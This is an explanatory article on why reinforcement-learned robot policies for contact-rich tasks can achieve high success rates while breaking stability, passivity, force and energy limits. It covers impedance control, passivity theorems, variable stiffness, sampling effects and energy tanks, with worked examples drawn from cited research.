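# Why robot policies trained by reinforcement learning can succeed at contact tasks and still break stability and energy limits

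## Robots that work by touch, and what a success rate measures

Contact-rich manipulation is robot work that needs sustained, changing contact with an object or surface, such as pushing a peg into a hole, sanding a panel or following a wall by touch. This work is hard to program by hand, so engineers often train a policy, a learned function that turns sensor readings into commands for the robot. They usually judge the policy by its task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot reached the goal, regardless of what happened during the trial.

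In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, for example, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to find the exit of a maze without a camera, by touching the walls and reading the forces at its wrist. The arm reached the exit in all 100 trials with each of three random seeds. The researchers did not enforce or evaluate any limit on the energy the controller used in those trials, and when they later imposed such limits, the policy broke them.

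The maze represents a construction task, laying electric cables in slots cut into a wall. In an earlier version, described in *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024), the arm had to move a peg 30 mm across through a channel 50 mm wide and about 70 cm long, with heavy balls in the way. The arm has to touch the walls to find the exit, and any touch can become a hard collision. An overly cautious policy also fails, because the balls move only if the arm pushes them.

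### Why contact is hard

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), defines a task as contact-rich when success requires dynamic, sustained contact in which motion and force depend closely on each other. This excludes picking up a box and setting it down, because the contact hardly changes after the grasp, and throwing and catching, because the contact lasts only an instant.

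Contact tasks are difficult partly because the equations of motion change abruptly. In free air, the motors and the tool's inertia determine how it moves. When the tool hits a wall, its speed towards the wall has to fall to zero very quickly. It may then stick until the sideways push exceeds what friction can resist, and then start to slide. Free motion, impact, sticking and sliding each have their own equations, and a peg that meets the rim of a hole half a millimetre off centre may go through these regimes in a different order from one that meets it squarely. According to the survey, a mathematical guarantee that holds in one regime can stop holding in the next.

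The other part is force. A robot under ordinary position control moves towards the commanded position and resists any deviation, so it behaves like a very stiff spring. Suppose that the robot and the wall each have a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, and that the commanded position is 1 mm inside the wall because of a small measurement error. Two of these springs pressed end to end act like a single spring with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, so the error produces a force of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg mass. If the robot's stiffness were 1,000 newtons per metre, the same error would produce about 1 newton.

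Suomalainen, Karayiannidis and Kyrki (2022), in *A Survey of Robot Manipulation in Contact*, observe that a robot with perfect knowledge of every position could insert a peg without controlling force. Force matters because that knowledge is uncertain. They also report that a robot that gives way under load can insert a peg into a hole whose clearance is smaller than the robot's positioning accuracy.

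### From the policy to the motors

Most learned policies for contact work do not drive the motors directly. A policy typically issues a new command roughly 10 to 100 times a second, and a faster controller turns that command into motor torques. In the maze study, Zhang and colleagues ran this controller at 1,000 updates a second on the real arm. The sampling period is the time between two updates of a digital command, which the computer holds constant in between. At these rates, it is 10 to 100 milliseconds for the policy and one millisecond for the controller, so the controller updates 10 to 100 times for each policy command.

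The controller is usually an impedance controller, which makes the robot behave like a spring and damper attached to a set point, the position towards which the virtual spring pulls. In one direction of motion its law is

F = K(x_set − x) − Dv

F is the force, in newtons, with which the controller drives the tool. The set point is x_set, and the tool's actual position and velocity are x and v. K is the stiffness, in newtons per metre, which determines how hard the spring pulls for each metre between the tool and the set point. D is the damping, in newtons for each metre per second, and the minus sign means this term always opposes the motion, as a shock absorber does. If a wall stops the tool short of the set point, v is zero and the tool presses on the wall with a force equal to K times the remaining distance.

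In the maze, the policy may place the set point up to 3 cm from the tool along each horizontal axis and choose a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. Kato, Balatti and colleagues (2022) treated 300 as low stiffness and 1,000 as high in *A Self-Tuning Impedance-based Interaction Planner for Robotic Haptic Exploration*, where a robot explored a maze without any learning. With the set point 3 cm inside a wall, the spring presses with 9 newtons at the lowest stiffness and 30 at the highest. If the set point is 3 cm away along both axes, it lies 4.2 cm from the tool, and the force at the highest stiffness is about 42 newtons. A single permitted command can therefore exceed the 2025 maze's force limit of 40 newtons, even before accounting for the speed of impact.

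Variable impedance control changes a controller's stiffness or damping during a task. In the 2024 maze experiments, policies with stiffness fixed at 300 broke the force limit least often, but they got stuck at the balls. The variable policy stiffened when it met an obstacle and pushed through. After training, it reached the exit in all 100 simulated trials without exceeding the force limit. *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (2019) had earlier reported that policies that set gains as well as positions did better than fixed-gain and direct-torque policies, especially where friction, stiffness or the place of contact was uncertain. The drawback is that the learned function now sets the stiffness. In both maze studies, damping (D) followed stiffness (K) automatically, but only as its square root, so raising K from 300 to 1,000 raises D by a factor of about 1.8.

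### How reinforcement learning trains a policy

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy receives a description of the situation, called the state, and outputs a command, called the action. The designer's formula then computes a number, called the reward. In the 2025 maze, the state is three forces, three torques and the tool's three coordinates, and the action is two displacements and two stiffnesses. The reward falls with distance from the exit, drops by 250 for a high-force collision and rises by 1,000 on arrival. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over a trial with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so an exit bonus twenty steps away adds about 122 to the return instead of 1,000.

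### What a success rate counts

The success rate is a separate measurement that experimenters usually take after training. It depends on how each trial ended and on any rules they used to cut trials short. In the maze, a push above the force limit ends the trial as a failure, so the perfect score gives some information about force. It gives none about energy, because no energy rule applied. The success rate is also an estimate. A policy that averaged one failure per hundred trials would still complete 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

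*Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two peg insertions that each count as one success, although the robot kept the peg in line with the hole throughout one and shoved the box out of position during alignment in the other. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) measured such differences between policies on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In packing a box, two policies succeeded in 54% and 48% of trials, but the one with the lower success rate moved with a quarter of the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, a sign of rough motion). Across all eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate scored best in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures. These policies had learned from human demonstrations rather than from reward, so the results show that success rates can miss rough motion, but not how often reinforcement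 learning produces it.

Some experimenters now define success more strictly. In *A Hierarchical Approach to Imitation Learning for Manipulation Tasks* (2026), a robot chisels out a sheet of material, and a trial is complete when the sheet comes away along the intended outline without a safety stop or an operator's help. To count as a success, the trial must also receive a score of at least 2 out of 3 from a reviewer. Peak chisel force is reported separately. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) includes a stage between reaching the object and finishing the task, at which the grasp must hold without slipping, excessive deformation or damage. Success rates under these different definitions are not comparable. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to report success, efficiency, constraint violations and the severity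 of those violations together, with a physical quantity such as peak force or injected energy where it applies. They would not call a policy safe if it succeeds by repeatedly exceeding force limits.

### Stability, passivity and contact force

A robot is stable if it stays within a bounded distance of its intended motion after a disturbance. One small test is to tap a tool that the robot is pressing on a table. The robot passes if the shaking dies away and fails if it grows. The result can depend on the table as well as the robot, so engineers use the term coupled stability when they treat the robot and the object it touches as one system.

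A system is passive if it can never give out more energy than it stored at the start plus whatever has been put in since. A real spring is passive. If its stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, compressing it by 3 cm stores ½ × 1,000 × 0.03², or 0.45 joules, and it can never return more than that. A robot's motors draw on a mains supply, so its hardware imposes no such limit, and a controller that imitates a spring may or may not keep to it. A system that is not passive is called active, and it can supply net energy to whatever it touches. Some tasks require this, such as pushing a heavy ball along a channel. The danger is energy that nobody has accounted for, which can feed a vibration or cause a sudden movement.

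Contact force is the push between the tool and the surface. Its peak, rate of change, and impulse (the force added up over time) all matter.

The robot can fail in three corresponding ways. It may vibrate against the object, feed net energy into it, or press too hard. These failures often occur together, but not always. For example, a tool that leans on a rigid wall with 100 newtons delivers no energy to the wall, because power is force times velocity and the wall does not move. A tool that swings a light door through a metre with 5 newtons delivers 5 joules, even though the force is too small to cause concern.

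### Broken limits, instability and damage

People who report these failures often run together three claims that need different evidence.

To decide whether a policy broke a stated limit, researchers compare a sensor log with a number that somebody chose. The number may be a force in newtons or an energy budget in joules, which the controller tracks in an energy tank, a running count of the energy it may still use. Zhang and colleagues raised their force threshold from its 2024 value to 40 newtons for the 2025 maze, so some pushes that counted as violations in the earlier study would pass in the later one. A tool that hits a steel fixture with 42 newtons for a few milliseconds and then settles has broken the 40-newton limit, even if the robot is stable and the fixture is unmarked. A proof of stability does not rule this out, because a controller that reliably brings the robot back to rest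 after a disturbance can exceed a force limit on the way.

Instability describes how motion develops over time, so showing it takes either a recording of the motion or a mathematical analysis. Suppose a robot presses a tool against a block of foam with 3 newtons of force. Someone taps the arm, and the tool begins to bounce, each bounce a little larger than the last. An operator stops the robot when the force reaches 10 newtons. The robot was unstable, even though the force stayed far below a 40-newton limit and the foam was undamaged.

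Someone has to inspect an object to establish whether it was damaged. A stable arm that presses on an eggshell with a steady 35 newtons, within the same force limit, may well crack it. The limit would be too high for an eggshell, but the force log would show no violation and the motion recording would show no growing oscillation.

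## Why stability with one object does not prove stability with another

Even without a learned policy, a robot that is stable in free air can become unstable when it picks up an ordinary object.

### A grasp that makes a stable robot unstable

Hogan and Buerger (2005), in *Impedance and Interaction Control*, work through this case with a simple robot, a mass m that slides along a line against friction b. The controller pulls the mass towards a target with two forces. One acts like a spring and is proportional to the position error, with gain K_P. The other is proportional to the error added up over time, with gain K_I. Engineers add this integral term because, with the spring force alone, the mass stops short of the target when a steady load pulls against it. The accumulated error keeps raising the force until the mass reaches the target.

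The trouble is that the integral term acts late. If the mass swings back and forth through the target, error builds up for as long as the mass stays on one side, so the integral force is greatest when the mass comes back through the target. At that moment it pushes the mass in the direction in which it is already moving. For a swing of angular frequency ω and velocity v, the integral force works out as (K_I/ω²)v, which is friction with the wrong sign. The swing dies away only if the real friction is larger, that is, if b > K_I/ω². The spring and the mass set the frequency at the limit of stability, ω² = K_P/m, so the condition in free air is

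K_I < bK_P/m

An object of mass m_e in the gripper slows the swing and gives the error longer to build up. The condition becomes

K_I < bK_P/(m + m_e)

Hogan and Buerger obtain the same two conditions from a standard algebraic test. Suppose the robot has a mass of 1 kg, friction of 10 N s/m and a K_P of 100 N/m, and a designer sets K_I to 700. Solving the equation of motion for several objects gives the following results.

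| Mass of the object | Upper limit on K_I | What a small vibration does when K_I = 700 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | halves about every 0.8 s |
| 0.4 kg | 714 | halves about every 16 s |
| 0.5 kg | 667 | doubles about every 7 s |
| 1 kg | 500 | doubles about every 1.2 s |

With the same controller, the robot is stable in free air and unstable with the 1 kg object. The instability with the 0.5 kg object is harder to detect from success rates. If the robot needs three seconds to carry the object to a bin, the vibration grows by only about a third in that time, and the trial counts as a success.

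For any positive K_I, a large enough mass will make this robot unstable. Hogan and Buerger explain that engineers seldom notice this because most robots are much heavier than what they lift. If the robot weighed 20 kg, a 1 kg object would lower the limit by only 5%. They expect more trouble in space or under water, where a robot can move very heavy objects without supporting their weight.

Testing a robot with many objects of one kind may not reveal instability either. Hogan and Buerger also analyse a robot made of two masses joined by a spring, like a somewhat flexible arm, whose controller responds to the measured contact force. In their calculations, this robot stays stable while holding any mass from 0.1 to 10 kg, but when it touches a very soft spring, with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, its vibrations double in size about every third of a second.

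### What passivity guarantees

Passivity offers a way to rule out such surprises without listing the objects. Let f be the force that the object exerts on the tool and v the tool's velocity, so that f times v is the power flowing into the robot. In symbols, the robot is passive if, for every motion and every time T,

∫₀ᵀ f v dt ≥ −E₀

where the integral is the net energy that has flowed into the robot and E₀ is the energy that it stored at the start.

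While the tool and the object touch, they move at the same velocity and push on each other with equal and opposite forces. Every joule that leaves one therefore enters the other. If both are passive, the robot's stored energy S_r rises by at most the integral of f v, and the object's stored energy S_o rises by at most minus the same integral. Adding the two cancels the exchange:

S_r(T) + S_o(T) ≤ S_r(0) + S_o(0)

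The robot and the object can exchange energy, but their total energy cannot grow, so a vibration cannot keep growing. This result is called the passivity theorem. Its only assumption about the object is that it is passive, so the object can have any mass, stiffness or complexity.

In *Interaction Stability*, a lecture at MIT, Hogan applies this argument to an ideal impedance controller. The controller's virtual spring stores energy and its virtual damper removes it, so the robot stays stable with any passive object that is stable on its own. This holds even if contact occurs somewhere unexpected, such as on one of the arm's links, but it requires a fixed set point and motors that deliver exactly the commanded force. The proof does not cover a policy that keeps moving the set point or changing the stiffness. Even a fixed virtual spring can add energy when a computer updates it only at intervals.

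Hogan also warns that passivity and stability are different properties. A mass on a frictionless rail is passive, but a light tap sends it along the rail for ever. To rule this out, theorists often require the robot to be output strictly passive, which means that it absorbs at least as much energy as some small damper would. For a robot that starts with no stored energy, the condition is

∫₀ᵀ f v dt ≥ ε ∫₀ᵀ v² dt

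for some fixed ε greater than zero. Now suppose that someone pushes the robot with an extra force e while it touches a passive object, which also starts with no stored energy. The object cannot supply net energy, so the push has to account for everything the robot absorbs:

ε ∫₀ᵀ v² dt ≤ ∫₀ᵀ e v dt

The size of the motion, measured as the square root of ∫v² dt, is therefore at most 1/ε times the size of the push, measured the same way. The same bound holds for every passive object.

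### Why nothing weaker will do

*Robust control of dynamically interacting systems* (Colgate and Hogan, 1988) proved that if a linear robot with a single direction of force and motion at the contact is not passive, some passive object will make it unstable. For such robots, no condition weaker than passivity can therefore guarantee stability with every passive object.

They used a standard frequency test, the Nyquist criterion, but resonance also explains the idea. At some frequency, a linear robot that is not passive behaves like a negative damper combined with a spring or a mass. If it is combined with a spring, attaching the right mass cancels the spring's effect at that frequency. If it is combined with a mass, attaching the right spring does the same. The robot and the attached object then resonate at a frequency where the robot supplies energy. An ideal spring or mass absorbs no net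 energy, so nothing stops the vibration from growing.

The grasping robot fits this pattern. With K_I at 700, the integral term outweighs friction at every frequency below 8.4 radians per second, or about 1.3 cycles per second. In free air, the robot's spring and mass resonate at 10 radians per second, which is above that range. Holding the 1 kg object lowers the resonance to 7.1 radians per second, which is within it.

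Hogan and Buerger conclude that if no spring and no mass can destabilise a linear robot, the robot is passive, and so no other passive object can destabilise it either. In principle, an engineer could therefore establish passivity by testing the robot with springs and masses alone, but would have to try all of them.

Learned policies are usually nonlinear, so it matters whether the converse covers nonlinear robots. *Converse passivity theorems* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2017) states it for nonlinear robots that are bounded, meaning that an input of finite energy produces a response of finite energy, and time-invariant, meaning that they respond in the same way whenever the input arrives. Their journal paper, *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017), makes a narrower claim, in which the object may be nonlinear but the robot must be linear. Part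 of the robot may change over time if that part is passive. The restriction to linear robots probably comes from the main tool in the proof, the S-procedure lossless theorem. It applies to sets of signals that remain in the set when added together or scaled, and the signals of a nonlinear robot do not generally form such a set.

The proof in the journal paper begins by supposing that one bound on the robot's response to a push holds for every bounded passive object. Both the object's passivity and the bound on the response are inequalities between energy-like integrals. The S-procedure theorem supplies a single number μ that ties these inequalities together for all possible signals. Setting the outside push to zero then leaves

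μ ∫ f v dt ≥ ∫ v² dt

over the whole motion, which is output strict passivity with ε equal to 1/μ. The robot has to be strictly passive in this sense, since plain passivity would not keep the response within a common bound.

For nonlinear robots, Khong and van der Schaft describe a weaker result from earlier work. If the robot is not passive, then for any given amount of energy, there is a passive object that can extract more than that from it. This object is designed for the particular robot and may not resemble any ordinary object, whereas for a linear robot an ordinary spring or weight is enough. The converse is therefore weaker evidence of a practical problem for a neural network than for a linear controller.

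### What a run of successes leaves open

A success rate measures performance only on the objects used in the trials. The perfect score in the maze, for instance, is evidence about that maze's walls and balls. More trials make the estimate more precise, but only for similar objects. The robot with K_I at 700 could move a thousand parts lighter than 0.4 kg without a failure and still be unstable with the first part that weighs 1 kg.

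A passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive object. Passivity is a property of the robot alone, so an engineer can use a model of the robot and its controller to check for it before choosing an object. Energy measurements at the tool can show that a robot violates the passivity inequality, but not that the inequality would hold for every other motion.

A robot that is not passive can also be stable with a particular object. Suppose the grasping robot has to pull its 1 kg object through thick oil, which adds 5 N s/m of drag. This raises the total friction to 15 N s/m and the limit on K_I from 500 to 750. The robot is no closer to being passive, but it is stable with this object because the oil absorbs the energy that the integral term supplies.

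### Whether passivity is too strict

The main objection to requiring passivity is that no real robot meets every passive object. If a workshop handles only parts lighter than 0.4 kg, the robot with K_I at 700 is stable with all of them. Making it passive would mean removing the integral term, since any positive K_I makes the robot unstable with a large enough mass. The robot would then stop short of its target under a steady load, and the workshop would gain only stability with objects it never uses.

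Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultimate Passivity*, call passivity a conservative approach that gives up performance to keep stability, and Tosun, in a thesis at Sabancı University, makes the same complaint about the tight limits it places on control gains. Buerger (2007), in *Relaxing passivity for human-robot interaction*, explains why this conflict arises in robots that exert large forces while in contact with people. Available motors cannot combine high force with a light touch, so the controller has to mask the robot's inertia and friction, which threatens stability. Enforcing passivity limits performance, often to a level that Buerger considers unacceptable. He implemented and compared two controllers, one that enforces passivity and one that relies on limited knowledge of how people's bodies respond. Buerger and Hogan (2007), in *Complementary Stability and Loop Shaping for Improved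 Human–Robot Interaction*, address the same class of robots. When a controller relies on assumptions about people's bodies, its stability guarantee covers the people who fit those assumptions and may fail for anyone else.

According to Hogan and Buerger's chapter, passivity need not reduce performance in principle, because it places no limit on stiffness. An ideal spring is passive however stiff it is. Any loss of performance comes from motors, sensors and computers that fall short of the ideal, so it varies from one robot to another.

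They also doubt that a designer can know the objects well enough to do without passivity. In a single task, an assembly robot may move empty-handed, carry a part, slide it along a guide and let go. If each stage needs its own controller, the robot has to know which stage it is in. The easiest way to identify an object is usually to touch it, so the contact has to be stable before the robot knows what it is touching. Allowing a margin of error in the robot's mass may not be enough, because a rigid guide removes a direction of motion and an elastic part adds a new way to vibrate.

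This reply applies most strongly to robots that explore by touch, like the arm in the maze, and least to a machine that handles the same few parts all day. For that machine, a proof or a thorough test that covers the parts' full range of weight and stiffness seems a reasonable substitute for passivity, though someone would have to repeat it when the parts change. Some researchers avoid the choice by building passivity or stability into the policy itself.

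Passivity can also look too weak a condition, since the theorem assumes that the object is passive too. Tosun notes that engineers may treat a person as passive, and that passive objects include every combination of masses, springs and dampers. But muscles can add energy, and so can the motor in a power drill or a second robot. *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound* (Roberts, Moore and Colgate, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people did not behave passively. It analyses a haptic device, a motorised handle through which a person feels a simulated object. If the person behaves at worst like a damper of strength −η, the device needs exactly η more physical damping than it would with a passive person.

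Khong and van der Schaft note that, in general, spare passivity in one system can make up for a lack of it in the other. Passivity is therefore a quantity to measure. A robot with spare damping can stay stable with a slightly active object, and a slightly active robot can be stable with objects that lose enough energy on their own.

A robot can hit something hard however large its passivity margin is. The inequality limits neither the initial stored energy E₀ nor how quickly that energy can be released. A robot that starts with 10 joules, about the energy of a 1 kg weight that has fallen a metre, can deliver all of it in one blow and remain passive.

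## How a learned policy puts energy into a contact, and why reward does not stop it

A learned policy moves the set point many times a second, and often changes the stiffness as well, and either change can add energy to the controller's virtual spring. Let e be the distance from the tool to the set point, so that the spring stores

E = ½Ke²

If the set point moves at velocity v_set and the tool at velocity v, then e grows at the rate v_set − v, and differentiating E gives

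dE/dt = ½(dK/dt)e² + Ke·v_set − Ke·v

Ke is the spring's force, so the last term is the power the spring delivers to the tool. The motors supply the other two terms, one when the stiffness changes and one when the set point moves, so both are zero for a fixed spring. The equation assumes the force follows the tool continuously, so it leaves out the energy that comes from updating a digital controller at intervals.

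### Changing the stiffness

Suppose a springy object pushes the tool 2 cm away from its set point while the stiffness K is 300 newtons per metre. The push stores 0.06 joules in the virtual spring. While the tool is at rest there, the policy raises K to 1,000. The stored energy rises to 0.2 joules, so the motors have added 0.14 joules, which the spring releases as the tool moves back. Once the tool reaches the set point, the spring is empty, and the policy can lower K to 300 again without removing any energy. A policy that repeats this cycle five times a second adds energy at an average rate of 0.7 watts.

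The controller's damper absorbs some of this energy. In the maze, the damping is about 1.41√K, which is 24 N s/m at the lowest stiffness and 45 at the highest. If the tool moves smoothly through the 2 cm and back five times a second, the damper absorbs about 0.34 joules per cycle, more than the 0.14 joules that the stiffness changes add. At one cycle a second, it absorbs only 0.07 joules, and the object gains the remaining 0.07. Slower motion reduces the energy the damper absorbs but not the energy the stiffness changes add, so no amount of damping makes this pattern passive for every motion.

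Some changes in stiffness are harmless. *Variable impedance control and learning* (Abu-Dakka and Saveriano, 2020) describes a rule that sets a joint's stiffness to k₀ + ae², where k₀ and a are constants and e is the joint's error, so the joint stiffens as the error grows. With a fixed set point and immediate updates, the stiffness at any given error is the same on the way out as on the way back. The softening on the way back therefore removes the energy that the stiffening added, and the joint behaves like an ordinary nonlinear spring. Energy builds up only if the stiffness at the same error is higher on the return. A policy that responds to contact forces can easily produce this pattern, because friction makes the force at a given position depend on the direction of motion.

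Changing stiffness can cause instability even when the robot touches nothing. Kronander and Billard (2016), in *Stability Considerations for Variable Impedance Control*, simulated robots holding a position in free air and found that they could be stable or unstable, depending on how the stiffness and damping varied. Suppose a mass swings about its set point, and the policy sets the stiffness K to 1,000 on the way in and 300 on the way out. Without damping, each half-swing is 1.83 times as wide as the one before. With the maze's damping, the swing of a 1 kg mass dies away almost at once, but the swing grows if the moving mass exceeds about 14 kg. Gasparri, Garabini and colleagues, in *Variable Stiffness Control for Oscillation Damping*, calculated that the reverse pattern, stiff on the way out and soft on the way in, is the best way to remove energy from a mass on a spring.

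Kronander and Billard give a condition that rules out such growth. For a mass m moving in one direction, there must be a single positive number α such that, at every moment,

αm ≤ D  and  dK/dt + α(dD/dt) ≤ 2αK

The inequalities follow from a modified energy that mixes position and velocity:

V = ½m(ė + αe)² + ½(K + αD − α²m)e²

Here ė is the rate of change of e. With a fixed set point and no outside force, the mass obeys më = −Dė − Ke, and differentiating V gives

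dV/dt = −(D − αm)ė² − ½(2αK − dK/dt − α dD/dt)e²

If both inequalities hold, neither term can be positive, so V cannot grow and the mass stays near its set point.

With constant damping, the second inequality becomes dK/dt ≤ 2αK, where α can be at most D/m. A 5 kg mass with 25 N s/m of damping allows an α of 5 per second, so the stiffness may grow at a rate of at most ten times its current value per second. Raising it from 300 to 1,000 then takes at least 0.12 seconds. A policy that acts every 50 milliseconds and makes this change in one command breaks the condition. The robot may still be stable, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The condition does not limit how fast the stiffness can decrease.

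*Adaptive Variable Impedance Control for a Modular Soft Robot Manipulator* (2021) extends the condition to a virtual mass that also changes. None of these inequalities involves the robot's position or velocity, so an engineer can check a planned stiffness profile before the robot moves. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) points out that when a person and a controller steer together, nobody knows the trajectory beforehand. A policy that chooses its stiffness by touch has the same problem, so the condition would have to be applied as a rate limit during the task.

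Kronander and Billard's condition also does not make the robot passive at the contact. Suppose the object slowly compresses the virtual spring by 2 cm, the policy takes 0.2 seconds to raise K from 300 to 1,000, and the tool then moves slowly back. Each such cycle satisfies the condition but gives the object almost 0.14 joules. Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, accordingly class the method as not passivity-based.

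Their own controller enforces an energy condition at every update. For a constant virtual mass in one direction, the condition is

½(dK/dt)e² ≤ Dė²

so the damper has to absorb energy at least as fast as the stiffness change adds it. The controller can also reduce its virtual mass, because a lighter mass at the same speed holds less energy. Damping and reduced mass help only while the tool is moving relative to its set point. If it is at rest away from the set point, the condition forbids any increase in stiffness unless the stiffness falls in another direction. That is awkward for a robot stuck against a heavy ball, which may need to stiffen before anything will move.

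### Moving the set point into a surface

Suppose that K is 1,000 newtons per metre and that the policy commands a 3 cm step into a rigid wall. The tool stays at the surface and presses with 30 newtons. If the software adds each step to the last set point, a second 3 cm step puts the set point 6 cm inside the wall and raises the force to 60 newtons, and ten steps would raise it to 300 newtons. If the software instead adds each step to the tool's measured position, the set point stays 3 cm inside the wall and the force stays at 30 newtons. A limit of 3 cm per command therefore bounds the spring's force only in the second case.

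Energy rises faster than force because it depends on the square of the distance. The spring stores 0.45 joules at 3 cm and 1.8 joules at 6 cm. If the surface gives way or the tool slips off its edge, this energy becomes kinetic energy. Without damping, 1.8 joules would accelerate a 2 kg tool to 1.3 metres per second.

Adding each step to the measured position limits the force but not the total energy. If the surface moves, the policy can keep placing the set point 3 cm ahead of the tool, so the spring never relaxes. A force of 30 newtons acting over a metre delivers 30 joules, less whatever the damper absorbs, whereas a passive spring could deliver only the energy already stored in it.

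Passivity does not limit force. When the set point is fixed 6 cm inside the wall, the controller is passive, but it presses on the wall with 60 newtons for as long as it runs, which exceeds the maze's limit of 40 newtons.

Passivity proofs for variable stiffness may also leave out the energy from a moving set point. Dinc and colleagues calculate the power entering the robot as the contact force times the tool's velocity relative to its desired position. This equals the force times the tool's velocity only while the desired position is fixed. If the set point moves 6 cm into a rigid wall, their calculation counts the resulting 1.8 joules as supplied from outside, although the wall has supplied none. Their theorem is valid for the power they define, but it does not bound the energy that a policy can deliver to an object by moving the set point.

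### Updating the force at intervals

Between updates, the computer holds the virtual spring's force constant, so the force matches an earlier position of the tool. It is slightly too low while the tool compresses the spring, because the earlier compression was smaller, and slightly too high while the tool moves back. The spring therefore returns more energy than it took in.

Suppose an object pushes the tool 2 cm away from its set point at 10 cm per second, and the tool then returns at the same speed. K is 1,000 newtons per metre and the sampling period is 50 milliseconds, so the tool moves 5 mm between updates. During the push, the held forces are 0, 5, 10 and 15 newtons, and the object does 0.15 joules of work on the spring. During the return, they are 20, 15, 10 and 5 newtons, and the spring does 0.25 joules of work on the object. The object therefore gains 0.1 joules in 0.4 seconds. With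 a sampling period of 1 millisecond, it would gain only 0.002 joules.

At a steady speed v, the held force differs from that of a true spring by KTv/2 on average, where T is the sampling period. This error always pushes in the direction of motion, so it acts like a negative damper of strength KT/2. The robot needs enough physical damping, such as friction in its joints, to absorb the extra energy. Colgate and Schenkel (1997) derived the exact requirement in *Passivity of a class of sampled-data systems*. A device that imitates a spring of stiffness K and a damper of strength B is passive if

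b > KT/2 + |B|

where b is the physical damping. With B = 0 and K = 1,000, a 1 millisecond loop needs 0.5 N s/m and a 50 millisecond loop needs 25. Roberts and colleagues found that one step of the original proof lacked a proper justification, and supplied it. Their proof assumes a linear controller with ideal sensors and motors.

Virtual damping makes the requirement stricter because the computer estimates velocity from the last two positions, so the estimate is late. For a vibration that reverses direction at every update, the estimated velocity has the wrong sign and the virtual damper pushes with the motion. With little physical damping, the virtual damper starts to add energy at about a quarter of the sampling frequency, which is 250 cycles per second in a 1 millisecond loop. Below that frequency it absorbs energy as intended, so an object that does not vibrate that fast may never reveal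 the violation.

Hulin, Preusche and Hirzinger (2006), in *Stability Boundary for Haptic Rendering*, calculated the stability limit of such a device when nobody is holding it, which they treat as the worst case. For a mass without friction and with the best choice of virtual damping, the highest stable stiffness is about 0.69m/T². A 5 kg mass with a 50 millisecond loop would therefore be stable up to about 1,370 newtons per metre. No stiffness satisfies Colgate and Schenkel's condition for that mass, because b is zero.

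If the force arrives one update late, the greatest stable stiffness falls considerably, to about 0.14m/T², or 290 newtons per metre in the same example. Roberts and colleagues show that, when B is zero, one update of delay triples the physical damping needed for passivity, from 25 to 75 N s/m in the 50 millisecond loop. Hulin and colleagues add that, with delay, some combinations that satisfy the original condition are unstable. So although the original condition is stricter than stability requires when there is no delay, with delay it guarantees neither passivity nor stability.

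A policy's own sampling period is the T in these formulas when the policy sends forces or torques directly to the motors. If it holds each command for 50 milliseconds, T is 50 milliseconds, and K is the change in commanded force for each metre of change in measured position. A neural network has no single K, because its response varies from one state to another. The formula therefore gives a rough estimate near one state and does not prove that the whole policy is passive.

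If the policy commands a set point to an impedance controller that runs every millisecond, T is 1 millisecond for the controller's spring. Holding the set point still for 50 milliseconds adds no energy. Energy enters when the set point jumps, and the term Ke·v_set accounts for it. The 50-millisecond period still matters if the policy moves the set point in response to the measured position. For example, if the policy pulls the set point back by 1 cm for every centimetre the tool advances, and the stiffness is 1,000 N/m, this reaction acts like a second spring of the same stiffness that updates only every 50 milliseconds. That spring requires 25 N s/m of physical damping. The maze policy also reacts to measured forces, which the condition does not cover.

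### The energy tank as an account

An energy tank allows a controller to add energy up to a fixed total. Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi applied the idea to changing stiffness in *A tank-based approach to impedance control with variable stiffness* (2013). Michel, Ott and Lee (2020), in *Passivity-based variable impedance control for redundant manipulators*, divide the stiffness into a constant part K_c and a varying part K_v. While energy remains, their tank level E_T changes at the rate

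dE_T/dt = βDv² − K_v e·v

The first term adds to the tank a share β, between 0 and 1, of the energy the damper absorbs. The second subtracts the power the varying part of the spring delivers to the tool. If the tool pushes back against this part, the second term changes sign and adds energy to the tank. When the tank's energy falls to a lower limit, the controller removes the varying part, leaving a spring of constant stiffness K_c.

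The energy in the constant spring and the tank together can then rise only if energy comes in through the tool. With F for the controller's total force on the tool and a fixed set point,

d/dt(½K_c e² + E_T) = −Fv − (1 − β)Dv²

The last term is never positive, so the controller is passive, with E₀ including the tank's initial energy. In the earlier example, a policy that uses low stiffness during compression and high stiffness during release would take 0.14 joules from the tank each cycle. If the tank were not refilled, 6 joules would last about 43 cycles, or just under nine seconds at five cycles a second.

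Zhang and colleagues use a broader account, which subtracts the power of the whole spring, Ke·v. It covers energy from both a moving set point and a change in stiffness. If the spring stiffens while the tool is at rest, the tank level does not fall until the tool moves. An account can also include the energy from sampling if the computer multiplies each held force by the distance the tool actually moves before the next update.

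The guarantee depends heavily on the size of the tank. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) observes that a tank leaves the controller's commands unchanged until it is empty, and calls this a trick for formally proving passivity that has limited significance for tasks in unstructured environments. *A Null-space based Approach for a Safe and Effective Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) warns that too much stored energy can permit behaviour that is unstable in practice. Michel and colleagues therefore stop refilling the tank above an upper limit. But a small tank empties sooner, and Dinc and colleagues note that an empty tank blocks every further change that would add energy, even a useful one, and that switching in and out of this state can make the robot jitter.

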